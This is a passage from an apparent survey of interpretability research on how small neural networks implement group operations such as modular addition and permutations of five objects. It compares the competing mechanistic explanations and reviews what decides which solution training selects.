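The size of a subgroup always divides the size of the group. Because 53 is prime, addition modulo 53 has no subgroups except the identity alone and the whole group, so these networks cannot be using cosets. The successful predictions do little to support the coset explanation, although a failed one would have counted against it.

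Wu and colleagues have a simpler explanation for what looked like the most distinctive result, the fall in loss by a factor of about five million on S5 when the network uses absolute values instead of setting negative totals to zero. Setting negative totals to zero is the same as taking half of each total plus half its absolute value. The plain halves cancel out across all the neurons, so only the absolute values affect the logits, and switching to absolute values roughly doubles them. When the loss is already tiny, doubling the logits roughly squares it. The square of the original loss, 1.97 × 10⁻⁶, is about 4 × 10⁻¹², so doubling alone accounts for most of the drop.

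### Why the logits fit both explanations

The most striking evidence for GCR, the algorithm that multiplies representation matrices, had been that the logits correlate with characters. Stander and colleagues found the same correlations in their networks and showed that coset tests would produce them too.

In GCR, the character of the standard representation is one less than the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place. These are the objects that ab and c send to the same place, so counting them is the same as counting the cosets that ab and c share. If every mistake lowered an answer's score by the same amount, the combined result of the 25 tests would be the character minus a constant.

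The evidence from the embeddings is ambiguous for a similar reason. A permutation can be written as a 5 × 5 table with a 1 wherever it sends object i to place j, and zeros elsewhere. These tables form a matrix representation of S5, which splits into the trivial and standard representations. Knowing which cosets a permutation belongs to therefore means knowing its matrix entries. An embedding that stores where each object goes will lie in the directions of the standard representation, whether or not the network uses the entries as a matrix.

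Stander and colleagues found no matrices beyond the sign, but this finding may partly depend on what counts as storing a matrix. The answers to the 25 tests are the matrix entries of ab, so a change of coordinates like the one Chughtai and colleagues used should also recover the entries from coset neurons.

Stander and colleagues also list observations that GCR does not predict:

- Neurons take nearly constant values on cosets. GCR would allow any mixture of matrix entries, and most mixtures take many different values.
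- Neurons for the same coset have similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons that belong to different but conjugate subgroups, and so often to the same representation, the average is about zero.
- Neurons for the same subgroup sometimes use one five-dimensional representation and sometimes the other, depending on the run. GCR would count these as different circuits, although Stander and colleagues say that they behave identically.
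- The loss falls when neurons output absolute values.

The results modulo 53 greatly weakened the last item. The other items show that GCR is incomplete, but a neuron that sorts permutations by where they send object 1 still uses a mixture of the standard representation's entries. The coset explanation has the opposite gap. Most subgroups involve several representations, yet each neuron uses only one, which Stander and colleagues saw in their networks but had no explanation for.

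### Heights of arrows

Wu and colleagues accepted both observations and asked how the neurons fit together. Their explanation uses a ρ-set, their term for a finite set of arrows that the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange. For the standard representation of S5, the smallest useful ρ-set is the familiar set of five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, one for each object.

Measuring how far each arrow reaches along any chosen direction in this space gives five heights, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The heights always sum to zero because the arrows are evenly spaced. In the neuron that tests whether 1 goes to 5, a contributes the height of arrow k, and b contributes minus the height of arrow m. The values that Stander and colleagues described are therefore heights of arrows.

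A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of arrows, 25 here, or several neurons that add up to the same effect. The earlier explanations missed that all these neurons measure heights along the same direction, so the circuit doesn't need extra neurons to recover the lost negative totals. For a candidate answer c, five tests check whether ab sends each object to the place where c sends it. Each of the five heights appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign in these tests, so the five totals sum to zero. Every total is zero if c is right. If c is wrong and the heights are all different, some totals are not zero, so at least one must be positive. The neuron for that total fires and lowers the logit of c.

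Because of the shared direction, changing a and b only shuffles which neuron gets which total, so the right answer's score is highest by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance, meaning that the score of c depends only on how c differs from ab.

With the heights above, however, the circuit penalises an answer that swaps two arrows of neighbouring height much less than one that swaps the highest and the lowest. Across all 120 answers, the standard character would then explain only 53 per cent of the variance in the circuit's logits, even though the circuit never makes an error. Chughtai and colleagues had attributed a poor fit to the characters to imperfect multiplication, but it can be a normal feature of the mechanism.

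Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input has this form if and only if it fits both earlier descriptions, meaning that it uses a single representation and is constant on the cosets of a subgroup. The cosets come from the arrows, because all permutations that send object 1 to the same place give the same height, and the neuron therefore responds identically to them. A later paper by He and colleagues derived part of this picture from the training process. Under their theorem, each neuron that squares its total settles on one representation and ends up measuring a single arrow along a single direction. The theorem does not require the arrow to belong to a small set, the condition that produces cosets.

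The size of the sets also explains why the networks in the survey learned the standard representation more often than standard-sign. The smallest set for the standard representation has five arrows and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for standard-sign has ten and needs 100, out of the 128 available. According to Wu and colleagues, ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest set matches how often networks learned them, while ranking them by dimension does not. The smallest set for the six-dimensional representation, which never appeared in the survey, has 20 arrows. A complete circuit would need 400 neurons, more than the survey's plain networks had. If this is why the representation never appeared, a much wider network might learn it.

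### From an explanation to a proof of accuracy

Wu and colleagues think the coset explanation leaves too much unspecified to account for a network's performance. Many choices of contributions cancel when the product is in the coset, but some of them would also give totals near zero when the product is outside it. The output weights only have to be lower inside the coset than outside, which allows very different logits. The explanation also omits the bias, a constant the network adds to each logit, although the bias was large in the trained networks.

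To measure how much an explanation accounts for, they used it to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy. A program receives the weights and a description of what each neuron is supposed to do, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the description exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer wins in the idealised network. For arrow circuits, one pair of inputs is enough because the margin is the same for all of them.
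3. Calculate from the weights how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones, allowing for the worst case.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this possible error. On these pairs the real network must be right.

A wrong description cannot produce a false guarantee, because the idealised network will differ greatly from the real one and few pairs will pass. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works, so the proof is interesting only if it is faster. The arrow proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for the full check, and the advantage grows with the size of the group.

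| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy over 100 networks |
|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% |
| Proof from cosets | 0% |
| Proof from arrows | 50.4% |

The guarantees averaged 50.4 per cent, but 45 networks had a guarantee of at least 95 per cent and about half had none. Many of the failures had an identifiable cause. In some networks the neurons did not share a common direction, and these networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, as if training had got stuck at a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of arrows had no neuron. The 55 networks with neither fault had an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent. The explanation covers less outside S5, where one or both faults appeared in 48 per cent of networks for the permutations of four objects and in 78 per cent for A5.

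The coset proof failed on every network, but this is weaker evidence against the coset explanation than it looks. Turning an informal explanation into a calculation involves choices, and Wu and colleagues concede that they may have assumed the worst more often than necessary. All 100 networks met both earlier descriptions, but the failures of the team's own proof led them to discover that about half of the networks did not fully work as they had thought.

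### Why more networks did not settle the dispute

Neither Chughtai nor Nanda appears to have published a reply to the coset paper. They were evidently on friendly terms with Stander and colleagues, who thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to "hold back for fear of offending [him]".

The three teams examined more than 400 networks between them, but the size of the sample at first made little difference to the question in dispute. Chughtai and colleagues found representations in every network they examined, and Stander and colleagues found cosets in every one of theirs. Because the same neurons have both properties, neither finding could have counted against the other explanation, however often the teams repeated it. Wu and colleagues made progress by working out how the neurons of a network relate to one another, which nobody had yet done for even one S5 network.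 The large sample became useful after that, because they had a test that a network could fail and could count how many failed.

This limits how useful a catalogue of circuits can be. The representations are still a sensible way to label its entries, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, still describes the trained networks as using a subset of them. A typical S5 network could be listed under "sign and standard" in all three explanations, but the entry for "standard" would describe the same weights differently in each. In the first, the hidden layer multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices; in the second, it runs 25 separate coset tests; in the third, it compares the heights of five arrows along one direction. So far, only the third has led to a guarantee that a network gets its answers right, and only for some networks.

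## Attempts to unite the solutions under one description (2025–2026)

By 2024, researchers had described two ways for a network to add numbers on a circle, the Clock and the Pizza, and had explained permutation networks by representations, cosets and arrows. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the solutions for modular addition as versions of one algorithm, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, and argue that the coset circuits of permutation networks fit the same pattern. In December 2025, several of the same researchers argued that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, does not arise naturally in trained networks. If they are right, the universality hypothesis holds for modular addition when we compare algorithms instead of circuits. That would tell us more if the shared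 description rules out many other possible solutions.

### Finding a number from its remainders

The exact Chinese Remainder Theorem is a result in number theory. Take the numbers from 0 to 5 and write down the remainders they leave after division by 2 and by 3:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder modulo 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder modulo 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

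No two columns are the same, so the two remainders identify the number. This reduces addition modulo 6 to two smaller problems, addition modulo 2 and addition modulo 3. For 4 + 5, the remainders modulo 2 are 0 and 1, which add up to 1. The remainders modulo 3 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, leaving 0. Only 3 has remainders 1 and 0, and 9 does leave 3 when divided by 6. The theorem guarantees that this works whenever the modulus is a product of factors that have no common divisor apart from 1.

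Each remainder corresponds to a coset. The odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 form one coset, and the multiples of three, 0 and 3, form another. The answer, 3, is the only number in both. Stander and colleagues had similarly described permutation networks as combining the results of many coset tests.

Waves can carry the same information. Modulo 6, a wave of frequency 3 alternates between 1 and −1, so it separates even numbers from odd ones. A wave of frequency 2 repeats every three numbers. If a network scores each candidate answer by adding the values of both waves at its distance from the correct sum, as in the Clock, the right answer to 4 + 5 scores 2 and the best wrong answers score 0.5.

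Addition modulo a prime such as 59 cannot be split into smaller problems, so the theorem does not help. Networks still learn to add modulo primes, which most of the earlier studies used.

### Simple neurons and approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues extend the idea to primes by looking at what a single neuron responds to. In their model, a "simple neuron" adds a wave in a, which peaks at some number s, to a wave in b of the same frequency, which peaks at some number t. As usual, the neuron outputs 0 if the sum is negative. Its output weights form a third wave of the same frequency, which peaks at s + t.

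Their main illustration compares a wave of frequency 11 on two neighbouring moduli, 66 and 67. The first is divisible by 11 and the second is prime:

| Number | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave modulo 66 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Wave modulo 67 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.999 |

The wave has exactly the same value on all multiples of 6 modulo 66, and these multiples form a coset. There is no such coset modulo 67, but the wave still falls only slightly with each step of 6. An approximate coset consists of a central number and the numbers within a certain number of equal steps on either side of it, using the step size that moves the wave least. The wave is positive on 33 numbers under either modulus, so a neuron that uses it responds in much the same way whether or not the modulus has factors.

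Suppose a neuron with this frequency peaks at 10 for a and at 20 for b, modulo 67. If a is 16 and b is 20, then a is one step from its peak and b is at its peak, so the total is 1.996, close to the maximum of 2. The output weights peak at 30 and are almost as high at 36, the right answer. But they are equally high at 24, so the neuron narrows the answer down to a family of numbers, not a single one. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other families, and the right answer belongs to all of them.

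A single neuron can also lower the score of the right answer. If a is 10 and b is 18, the contributions are 1 and −0.47, so the neuron still fires, but its output weight for the right answer, 28, is negative. The network corrects for this with many neurons that have the same frequency but different peaks. Together, they produce a score that is highest at a + b, which is the wave that Nanda and colleagues had found in the logits.

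The general method is therefore to choose a modest number of frequencies, give each a cluster of neurons with varied peaks, and add up the results. McCracken and colleagues compare this method to a textbook algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. They consider Clocks and Pizzas two implementations of the same method.

### How many frequencies are enough

One frequency can identify the answer when the modulus is prime, but only by a tiny lead over the nearest wrong answers. McCracken and colleagues estimate how many are needed for a comfortable lead. They assume that the frequencies are random and equally strong, so that with m frequencies the right answer scores m. Let n be the modulus, δ the required lead as a share of the right answer's score, and ρ the required probability of achieving that lead over every wrong answer. Their condition, in which ln is the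 natural logarithm, is

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. 2 ln 59 is 8.16.
2. 2 − 2ρ is 0.2, and −2 ln 0.2 is 3.22, so the numerator is 11.37.
3. π/0.1 is 31.4, whose logarithm is 3.45, so the denominator is 2.45.
4. The ratio is 4.65, so five frequencies are enough.

With five frequencies, the right answer scores 5, and there is at least a 90 per cent chance that every wrong answer scores less than 4.5. The number of frequencies needed grows slowly because it depends on n only through its logarithm. With the same settings, a modulus of 113 requires six frequencies, and a modulus of 4,999 requires nine of the 2,499 available.

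The result appears as a theorem, but its proof replaces cosines with a rough approximation and estimates a probability from the volume of overlapping balls. The formula seems conservative. The step before the last simplification gives a success rate of about 98 per cent for five frequencies modulo 59, and about 94 per cent for four.

The slow growth is a more meaningful prediction than any particular number. McCracken and colleagues say it is unclear which values of ρ and δ describe real networks, and different values give different estimates. In the 2023 survey, transformers trained on addition modulo 113 had learned three or four frequencies and plain networks 10 to 15, so the estimate of six fits neither. The formula also gives only the number of frequencies that suffice for a given lead and does not predict when training will stop adding them.

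### Tests across architectures, depths and moduli

McCracken and colleagues tested the description on plain networks and transformers with one to four layers. The transformers included the constant-attention and ordinary-attention versions from the work on Clocks and Pizzas.

To check whether the number of frequencies grows slowly with the modulus, they trained plain networks with moduli from 3 to 4,999 and transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013. The moduli included primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many divisors, such as 720. In all three architectures, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

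The one large exception was plain networks with a single hidden layer and no embedding, in which each input symbol connects directly to the hidden neurons. These learned all of the roughly n/2 frequencies. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, from around 30 for moduli between 59 and 66. Earlier studies had reported both kinds of result, and this comparison shows which changes to the network produce the difference.

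But it does not show why the change has this effect. The formula does not include depth or embeddings, so it cannot predict which networks will use few frequencies. McCracken et al. say they do not know the cause, and networks may be learning something significantly different that everyone has missed. He et al. have since explained one side of the contrast. They proved that in networks without an embedding whose neurons square their summed inputs, random initial weights spread the neurons evenly over all the frequencies. A wide enough network of this kind should therefore contain every frequency.

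McCracken and colleagues also tested whether neurons really are simple by fitting waves to them, replacing the neurons with the fitted waves and measuring accuracy again. They trained ten networks for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, and for many combinations all ten still answered everything correctly after the replacement. In plain networks, a wave in a plus a wave in b was enough for neurons in every layer. In transformers this held for the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in a + b. The team also trained 500 networks with one hidden layer for each width and architecture, and the narrower networks had more neurons that mixed in a second frequency.

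The same analysis explained part of what Zhong and colleagues had left open about networks without clean circles. When McCracken and colleagues reproduced these embeddings, the looping curves appeared where the two principal components in a plot came from different frequencies, so the curves don't necessarily indicate additional algorithms.

### Discs and tori

McCracken and colleagues had shown that neurons in different architectures resemble one another. In the December 2025 study, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined whole clusters of neurons. They again used addition modulo 59 and compared four architectures:

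- a plain network that adds the embeddings of a and b before the hidden layer
- a plain network that places the two embeddings side by side
- a transformer with constant attention, previously associated with the Pizza
- a transformer with ordinary attention, previously associated with the Clock

Their theorem concerns the totals that neurons of one frequency compute before they set negative values to zero. Write A and B for the angles of a and b on the circle. A simple neuron computes cos(A + φ) + cos(B + ψ), where the phases φ and ψ determine where the two waves peak. If the phases are equal, the total can be rewritten as

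(cos A + cos B) cos φ − (sin A + sin B) sin φ

The two brackets are the same for every neuron in the cluster, and only the factors cos φ and sin φ differ. A cluster of any size therefore receives just two numbers, which are twice the coordinates of the average point in the Pizza. Over all pairs of inputs, these points fill a disc.

If the phases differ from neuron to neuron, the cluster needs four numbers, the cosine and sine of A and the cosine and sine of B. Each input then has its own circle, and each pair of inputs has its own point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Flattening the torus into the disc loses some information, because all pairs of opposite numbers land at the centre, as in the Pizza.

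These assumptions rule out the Clock's representation, because a sum of one wave in a and one wave in b contains no products. The theorem assumes this sum rather than proving it, so the evidence against the Clock comes from measurements of trained networks.

#### Comparing distributions of networks

For the first measurement, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a Pizza and one as a Clock. In one cluster from each, two principal components accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance in the neurons' totals, as expected for a disc. The neurons in the supposed Clock also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together on the circle, previously considered a mark of the Pizza. In a network with side-by-side embeddings, four components each accounted for about 25 per cent of the variance, as expected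 for a torus.

To go beyond single examples, they trained many networks and measured how well the phases matched. They picked neurons at random, relabelled the numbers so that every wave had frequency 1, and recorded the pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most. If the phases are equal, a and b are the same at this point. In a second version, they used the centre of a neuron's activity instead of its peak. They then compared architectures using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero if they are identical:

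| Architectures compared | Difference, using peaks | Difference, using centres |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Added embeddings and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Ordinary attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.199 | 0.213 |
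| Added and side-by-side embeddings | 0.289 | 0.261 |

The two transformers are the most similar pair by both versions of the measure, though the difference between them is still statistically significant. A figure caption gives different values for this difference (0.024 and 0.018), but they do not change the ranking.

The paper is also inconsistent about its sample size. The main text gives the sample as 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, which sounds like a total, but two appendices say the team trained 703 of each architecture, which would make 2,812. The second reading is more likely, because the main text also refers to thousands of trained networks.

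For deeper networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used a topological method that counts holes. A disc has none, a circle has one, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed space. Across 100 seeds per model, the first layer was usually a disc in the two transformers and the network with added embeddings, and a torus in the network with side-by-side embeddings. Later layers tended towards a circle in all four models because the answers lie on a circle.

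A network that adds its embeddings applies the same weights to a and b, so its phases have to match and the disc is inevitable. A network with constant attention has little more freedom. The disc is most informative in networks with ordinary attention, which could have learned something else. The torus explains why networks with side-by-side inputs, including the ones that Sager and colleagues trained in 2026, look like Clocks on the older measure of distance irrelevance. These networks keep the two inputs separate, so they respond about equally strongly however far apart the numbers are.

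The disc is also consistent with much of the earlier work on the Clock. Nanda and colleagues had found the sine and cosine of a + b in the hidden neurons' outputs, while the disc describes their inputs. Both can be true if the neurons do most of the multiplying, as they did at three of the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Attention also contributes in the transformers with ordinary attention, where a few neurons already contained a wave in a + b before setting negative totals to zero. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute this to attention acting as a weak extra layer.

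### Whether the unity lies in the networks or in the description

Any two networks that give the same answers are alike at some level of description. At the most general level, the networks here all add modulo n. A claim of universality is therefore interesting only if the shared description might not have fit, and parts of the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem description were almost certain to fit.

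McCracken and colleagues report that they first expected networks to learn the exact theorem when the modulus has suitable factors. Early results looked promising, but the networks often learned only one frequency that matched a factor, alongside others that did not, and the neurons of both kinds looked the same. The team then widened the notion of a coset to cover both kinds. Scientists often revise hypotheses this way, but the results that prompted the wider notion do not count as evidence for it.

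The wider notion also excludes very little. One of the paper's theorems is that simple neurons fire only on approximate cosets, but according to its own appendix, any wave would satisfy this theorem. The definition puts no useful limit on the number of steps, so even the full set of numbers counts as an approximate coset. In the example of 10 + 18 modulo 67, the neuron fires even though the right answer is 22 steps from its peak, out of a maximum of 33. Saying that a neuron fires on an approximate coset therefore adds almost nothing to saying that it follows a wave.

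The connection with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is also loose. McCracken and colleagues point out that the theorem splits a problem into at most about log n parts and that networks learn about log n frequencies. But the number of parts depends on the factors of n. 66 splits into three parts (2, 3 and 11), while 59 and 64 cannot be split, because 59 is prime and the factors of 64 all share the divisor 2. The number of frequencies a network learns follows the same smooth curve whether n is prime, a power of 2 or neither. One would expect this curve if random frequencies have to separate the right answer from all the others, an explanation that does not involve factors.

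Other predictions could have failed. First-layer neurons in a transformer with ordinary attention could have contained large products of waves in a and b, as the Clock suggests, but most did not. The number of frequencies could have grown in proportion to the modulus. On addition modulo 66, McCracken and colleagues also looked for a preference for frequencies that give exact cosets, and found one in every architecture across 5,000 networks. Some unevenness was to be expected, since relabelling the numbers cannot turn a frequency that shares a factor with 66 into one that does not, but the preference could have gone the other way.

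The architectures tested therefore share a common core. Their first-layer neurons mostly add a wave in a to a wave in b, and setting negative totals to zero does most of the multiplying. This claim is more modest than that of a universal algorithm, but more specific, and the experiments support it well.

#### What still differs

Networks that share this core can still differ in their frequencies, how many they have and whether their phases match. The two published examples from 2023 also differ in their logits, although their first layers both form discs. The supposed Clock's distance irrelevance of 0.85 implies that the distance between the inputs explains at most 28 per cent of the variance in the right answer's logit. For the Pizza, with a score of 0.17, the upper limit is 97 per cent. Predicting which sums a network is likely to get wrong after damage to one of its circles would require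 knowing this difference.

Which networks count as alike depends on the measure. In their main text, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the two transformers and the network with added embeddings nearly the same, because the neurons in all three peak at similar places. In an appendix, they apply the two older measures from 2023 and conclude that the transformers are far from simple addition of the embeddings. On one of those measures, gradient symmetricity, the two transformers differ by 0.775, which they label very strong. This value is not directly comparable with those in the table above, but it shows that the original distinction captured a real difference.

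In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained plain networks with 256 hidden neurons and no embedding on addition modulo 97, using 15 seeds. The input weights of most neurons followed a square wave, which jumps between a high and a low value with little in between, rather than a smooth cosine. As in earlier results, the input and output weights of these neurons had the same frequency, and the output wave peaked at the sum of the two input peaks. The frequencies were spread over nearly the whole range from 1 to 48, in line with what McCracken and colleagues had reported for plain networks without an embedding.

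Square waves contradict the simple-neuron model but fit the idea of approximate cosets, perhaps better than cosines do. With square waves, a neuron fires strongly only when a and b each lie in a high region, so it comes close to testing whether each belongs to a particular set. This helps the general theory, but it also shows how much variation the theory allows.

They also reveal a weakness in testing neurons by replacement. When Swaroop replaced all the weights of the trained networks with ideal cosines, accuracy on unseen pairs fell only from 99.98 to 99.96 per cent. With ideal square waves at the input, it was 99.92 per cent. A network can therefore keep its accuracy when cosines replace its weights even if it never learned cosines, so the test shows that a description is good enough to do the task but not that it is accurate.

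The same experiments show that networks can contain much the same algorithm, by the abstract description, and still behave differently. When Swaroop trained networks on data in which 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, they got only 0.40 per cent of unseen pairs right. Yet the neurons with clear waves still had matching frequencies and the usual relation between their peaks. Rebuilding the networks from those frequencies and peaks, with square waves at the input, raised the accuracy to 95.8 per cent.

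### Groups between addition and permutations

McCracken and colleagues conjectured that networks use cosets or approximate cosets for every group, but they had tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' results for permutations. They regarded the two as opposite extremes, because addition modulo a prime is the group with the least structure and every finite group is contained in some group of permutations. They named the lack of tests on groups in between as a core limitation. This limitation is serious because their definition of an approximate coset uses steps around a circle, so a group that does not lie on a circle needs a new definition.

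Work on other groups soon followed, much of it from the same researchers. *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, a 2025 workshop paper by McCracken, Wei and colleagues, reported exact and approximate coset circuits in plain networks trained to multiply the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* (2026) extended this to transformers and found that the number of clusters again grows only logarithmically. It described each cluster as a Cayley graph, a diagram with a dot for every member of a group and lines showing where multiplication by a chosen member leads. For modular addition, these lines are the equal steps round the circle.

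Elementary p groups are closer to modular addition. Their members are lists of numbers added place by place modulo a prime p. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026) found neurons that respond only to exact cosets. The clusters formed tori, and the networks as a whole followed a multidimensional version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

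The alternating groups, which consist of the even permutations, needed a broader description. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, lists work from July 2026 that identifies the clusters in these networks as Schreier coset graphs. In such a graph, each dot stands for a coset instead of a single group member. For example, sorting the permutations of five objects by where they send object 1 gives five cosets, so the graph has five dots, which correspond to the five arrows of Wu and colleagues. For modular addition, Schreier graphs reduce to Cayley graphs, so the new description includes the old one.

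These results support the conjecture, because networks trained on the new groups could have shown no coset structure. But the shared object has changed from cosets to approximate cosets, then to Cayley graphs and then to Schreier graphs, and the last two changes each came with a new family of groups. A stronger test would fix the definition and predict the clusters for an unfamiliar group before training networks on it.

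Representations offer a competing way to unify the results, and researchers have not had to redefine them for each group. The theorem of He and colleagues already covers every finite group, though only in an idealised setting. For modular addition the two approaches describe the same neurons, since a wave of one frequency is one irreducible representation. On other groups their descriptions could differ. *How a network learns a finite group*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small test on a dihedral group and a related group in which cosets added nothing to what the networks' representations already explained.

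## What decides which solution a network learns (2023–2026)

The 2023 survey showed that networks differing only in random seed can learn different representations of the same group, but listing the outcomes does not explain them. A law that predicted the outcome from the training conditions would also cover networks nobody has trained. Researchers have looked for one in the penalty on large weights, the random initial weights, the structure of the task and the learning rule. In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* was still inviting mathematicians to work out which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data.

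### The largest margin

A network's margin on one example is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. Its margin on a dataset is the smallest of its margins on the individual examples. Scaling up the weights increases the margin without changing any prediction, so a fair comparison holds the total size of the weights fixed. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) worked out which networks have the largest margin under that constraint.

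Training with a weight penalty favours such networks because it minimises the loss plus the penalty. Once every answer is right, the loss falls roughly exponentially as the margin grows. With only one possible wrong answer, a margin of 14 already gives a loss of about one millionth. Many networks can reach that loss, but one with a larger margin for its size reaches it with smaller weights and so has a smaller penalty. As the penalty is weakened towards zero, the network with the lowest total approaches the largest possible margin for its size.

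Morwani and colleagues applied this to a network with one hidden layer and no embedding, in which each neuron squares its total input. A neuron's average contribution to the margin there is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of the strengths of the neuron's waves in a, in b and in the output. If a neuron divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2.83. The two products add up to 71 per cent of what a single frequency would give, so each neuron contributes most when it uses one frequency.

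The network as a whole does best with all of them. In the earlier example of addition modulo 7, suppose the cosine scores have a total strength of 1, split evenly over the frequencies in use:

| Frequencies in use | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.17 |

The six wrong answers average −0.17 no matter how the strength is split among the three frequencies. The highest of the six is therefore as low as possible when they are all equal, which happens only when the three frequencies have the same strength.

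The argument also requires a penalty that does not discourage spreading the output across many neurons. Morwani and colleagues used the sum of the cubes of the neurons' weight lengths. A neuron's output also grows with the cube of its weight length, so the penalty for a given total output is the same however many neurons share it. They proved that with at least 4(n − 1) neurons, every network with the largest margin for a prime modulus n has one frequency per neuron and at least one neuron for every frequency. Networks they trained under these conditions approached the predicted margin and contained all the frequencies.

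A similar theorem for S5 predicts all six non-trivial representations, but it applies only to networks with at least 1,190 neurons. The plain networks in the survey usually had 128. Morwani and colleagues trained an S5 network that matched the prediction, with more neurons for the larger representations. Training can therefore produce the six-dimensional representation, which never appeared in the survey's 50 runs.

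#### Where the prediction stops applying

The theorems assume that the network trains on the complete table, so there are no unseen pairs to generalise to. They also assume neurons that square their input, a wide enough network and the unusual penalty. In networks trained on addition modulo 71 with ordinary neurons and weight decay, a neuron's strongest frequency typically held about 90 per cent of its power, so the pattern was only approximate. For some groups, the largest margin requires only some of the representations. The condition that guarantees that all of them are used holds for permutations of up to five objects, which excludes S6.

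Extra layers probably matter too. Suppose the output of each frequency's circuit grows with the cube of its weights, while the penalty adds up their squares, as ordinary weight decay does. One circuit of size 1 then gives an output of 1 with a penalty of 1, but eight circuits of size 0.5 give the same output with a penalty of 2, so the penalty favours a few strong frequencies. In a network with one hidden layer and no embedding, the output grows only with the square of the weights, so spreading it over more frequencies does not increase the penalty. A trainable embedding or a second hidden layer multiplies the output by another factor of the weights. This may partly explain why McCracken and colleagues found that either addition reduced the number of frequencies to a handful, but the theorems do not cover those networks.

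In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out another limit of the theorem. It describes the network with the largest margin, but not when that network's structure forms. In 20 of their runs, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to over 90 per cent while the training loss stayed above zero and varied by less than 8 per cent.

The margin also cannot explain why a network that learns only a few frequencies learns those particular ones. All frequencies are equivalent modulo a prime, so none has a larger margin by itself, and the choice must depend on something in the individual run.

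### The initial weights

Random initial weights contain a little of every frequency, some by chance more than others. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, followed what happens to these traces inside a single neuron. For each frequency, let α be the strength of the wave in the neuron's input weights and β the strength of the wave in its output weights. In their network both inputs share the same weights, so in a working neuron the output wave has twice the phase of the input wave. Let D be the angle by which it misses that phase. With squaring neurons, small initial weights and the complete table modulo n, the early growth rates are approximately

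- for α: 2nαβ cos D
- for β: nα² cos D

Both strengths grow faster when the misalignment D is small, and training also reduces D. If two frequencies start equally strong with misalignments of 10° and 80°, the first initially grows almost six times as fast. Its lead then widens because stronger frequencies also grow faster. A proof by He and colleagues shows that when all frequencies start with equal strength, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate the neuron. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

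But predicting each neuron's frequency may not be informative about the network as a whole. There are only 11 frequencies modulo 23, and the trained network had 512 neurons, so every frequency dominated some of them. A different seed would change which frequency dominated each neuron, but the network would still have all 11. This agrees with the even spread over frequencies that He and colleagues proved in their paper on group composition.

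*Survival of the Fittest Representation* tested the idea in networks whose list of frequencies does vary, which had a trainable embedding and two hidden layers. Typically three to five frequencies survived training. The researchers took ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other initial weights and the choice of training pairs. The stronger a frequency was in the initial embedding, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. Interventions supported a causal link. When the researchers made one frequency much stronger than the rest, it survived in nearly every run, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did.

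However, the embedding alone does not determine which frequencies a network ends with, because runs from the same embedding ended with different ones. In one experiment, networks started with two strong frequencies and all the others reduced almost to zero. The strongest always survived, but some networks also ended up with frequencies that had started near zero.

The paper also reports a classifier that predicted survival with 83.8 per cent accuracy, using each frequency's initial strength and its growth in the first few training steps. However, there are 29 frequencies modulo 59, the paper's main modulus. If three to five survive, predicting that all of them fail would be right 83 to 90 per cent of the time. The classifier therefore adds little unless its test data contained a much larger share of survivors. The correlation and the interventions are better evidence, but they only support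 estimating each frequency's odds of survival, not predicting exactly which frequencies will survive.

### Computing the destination before training

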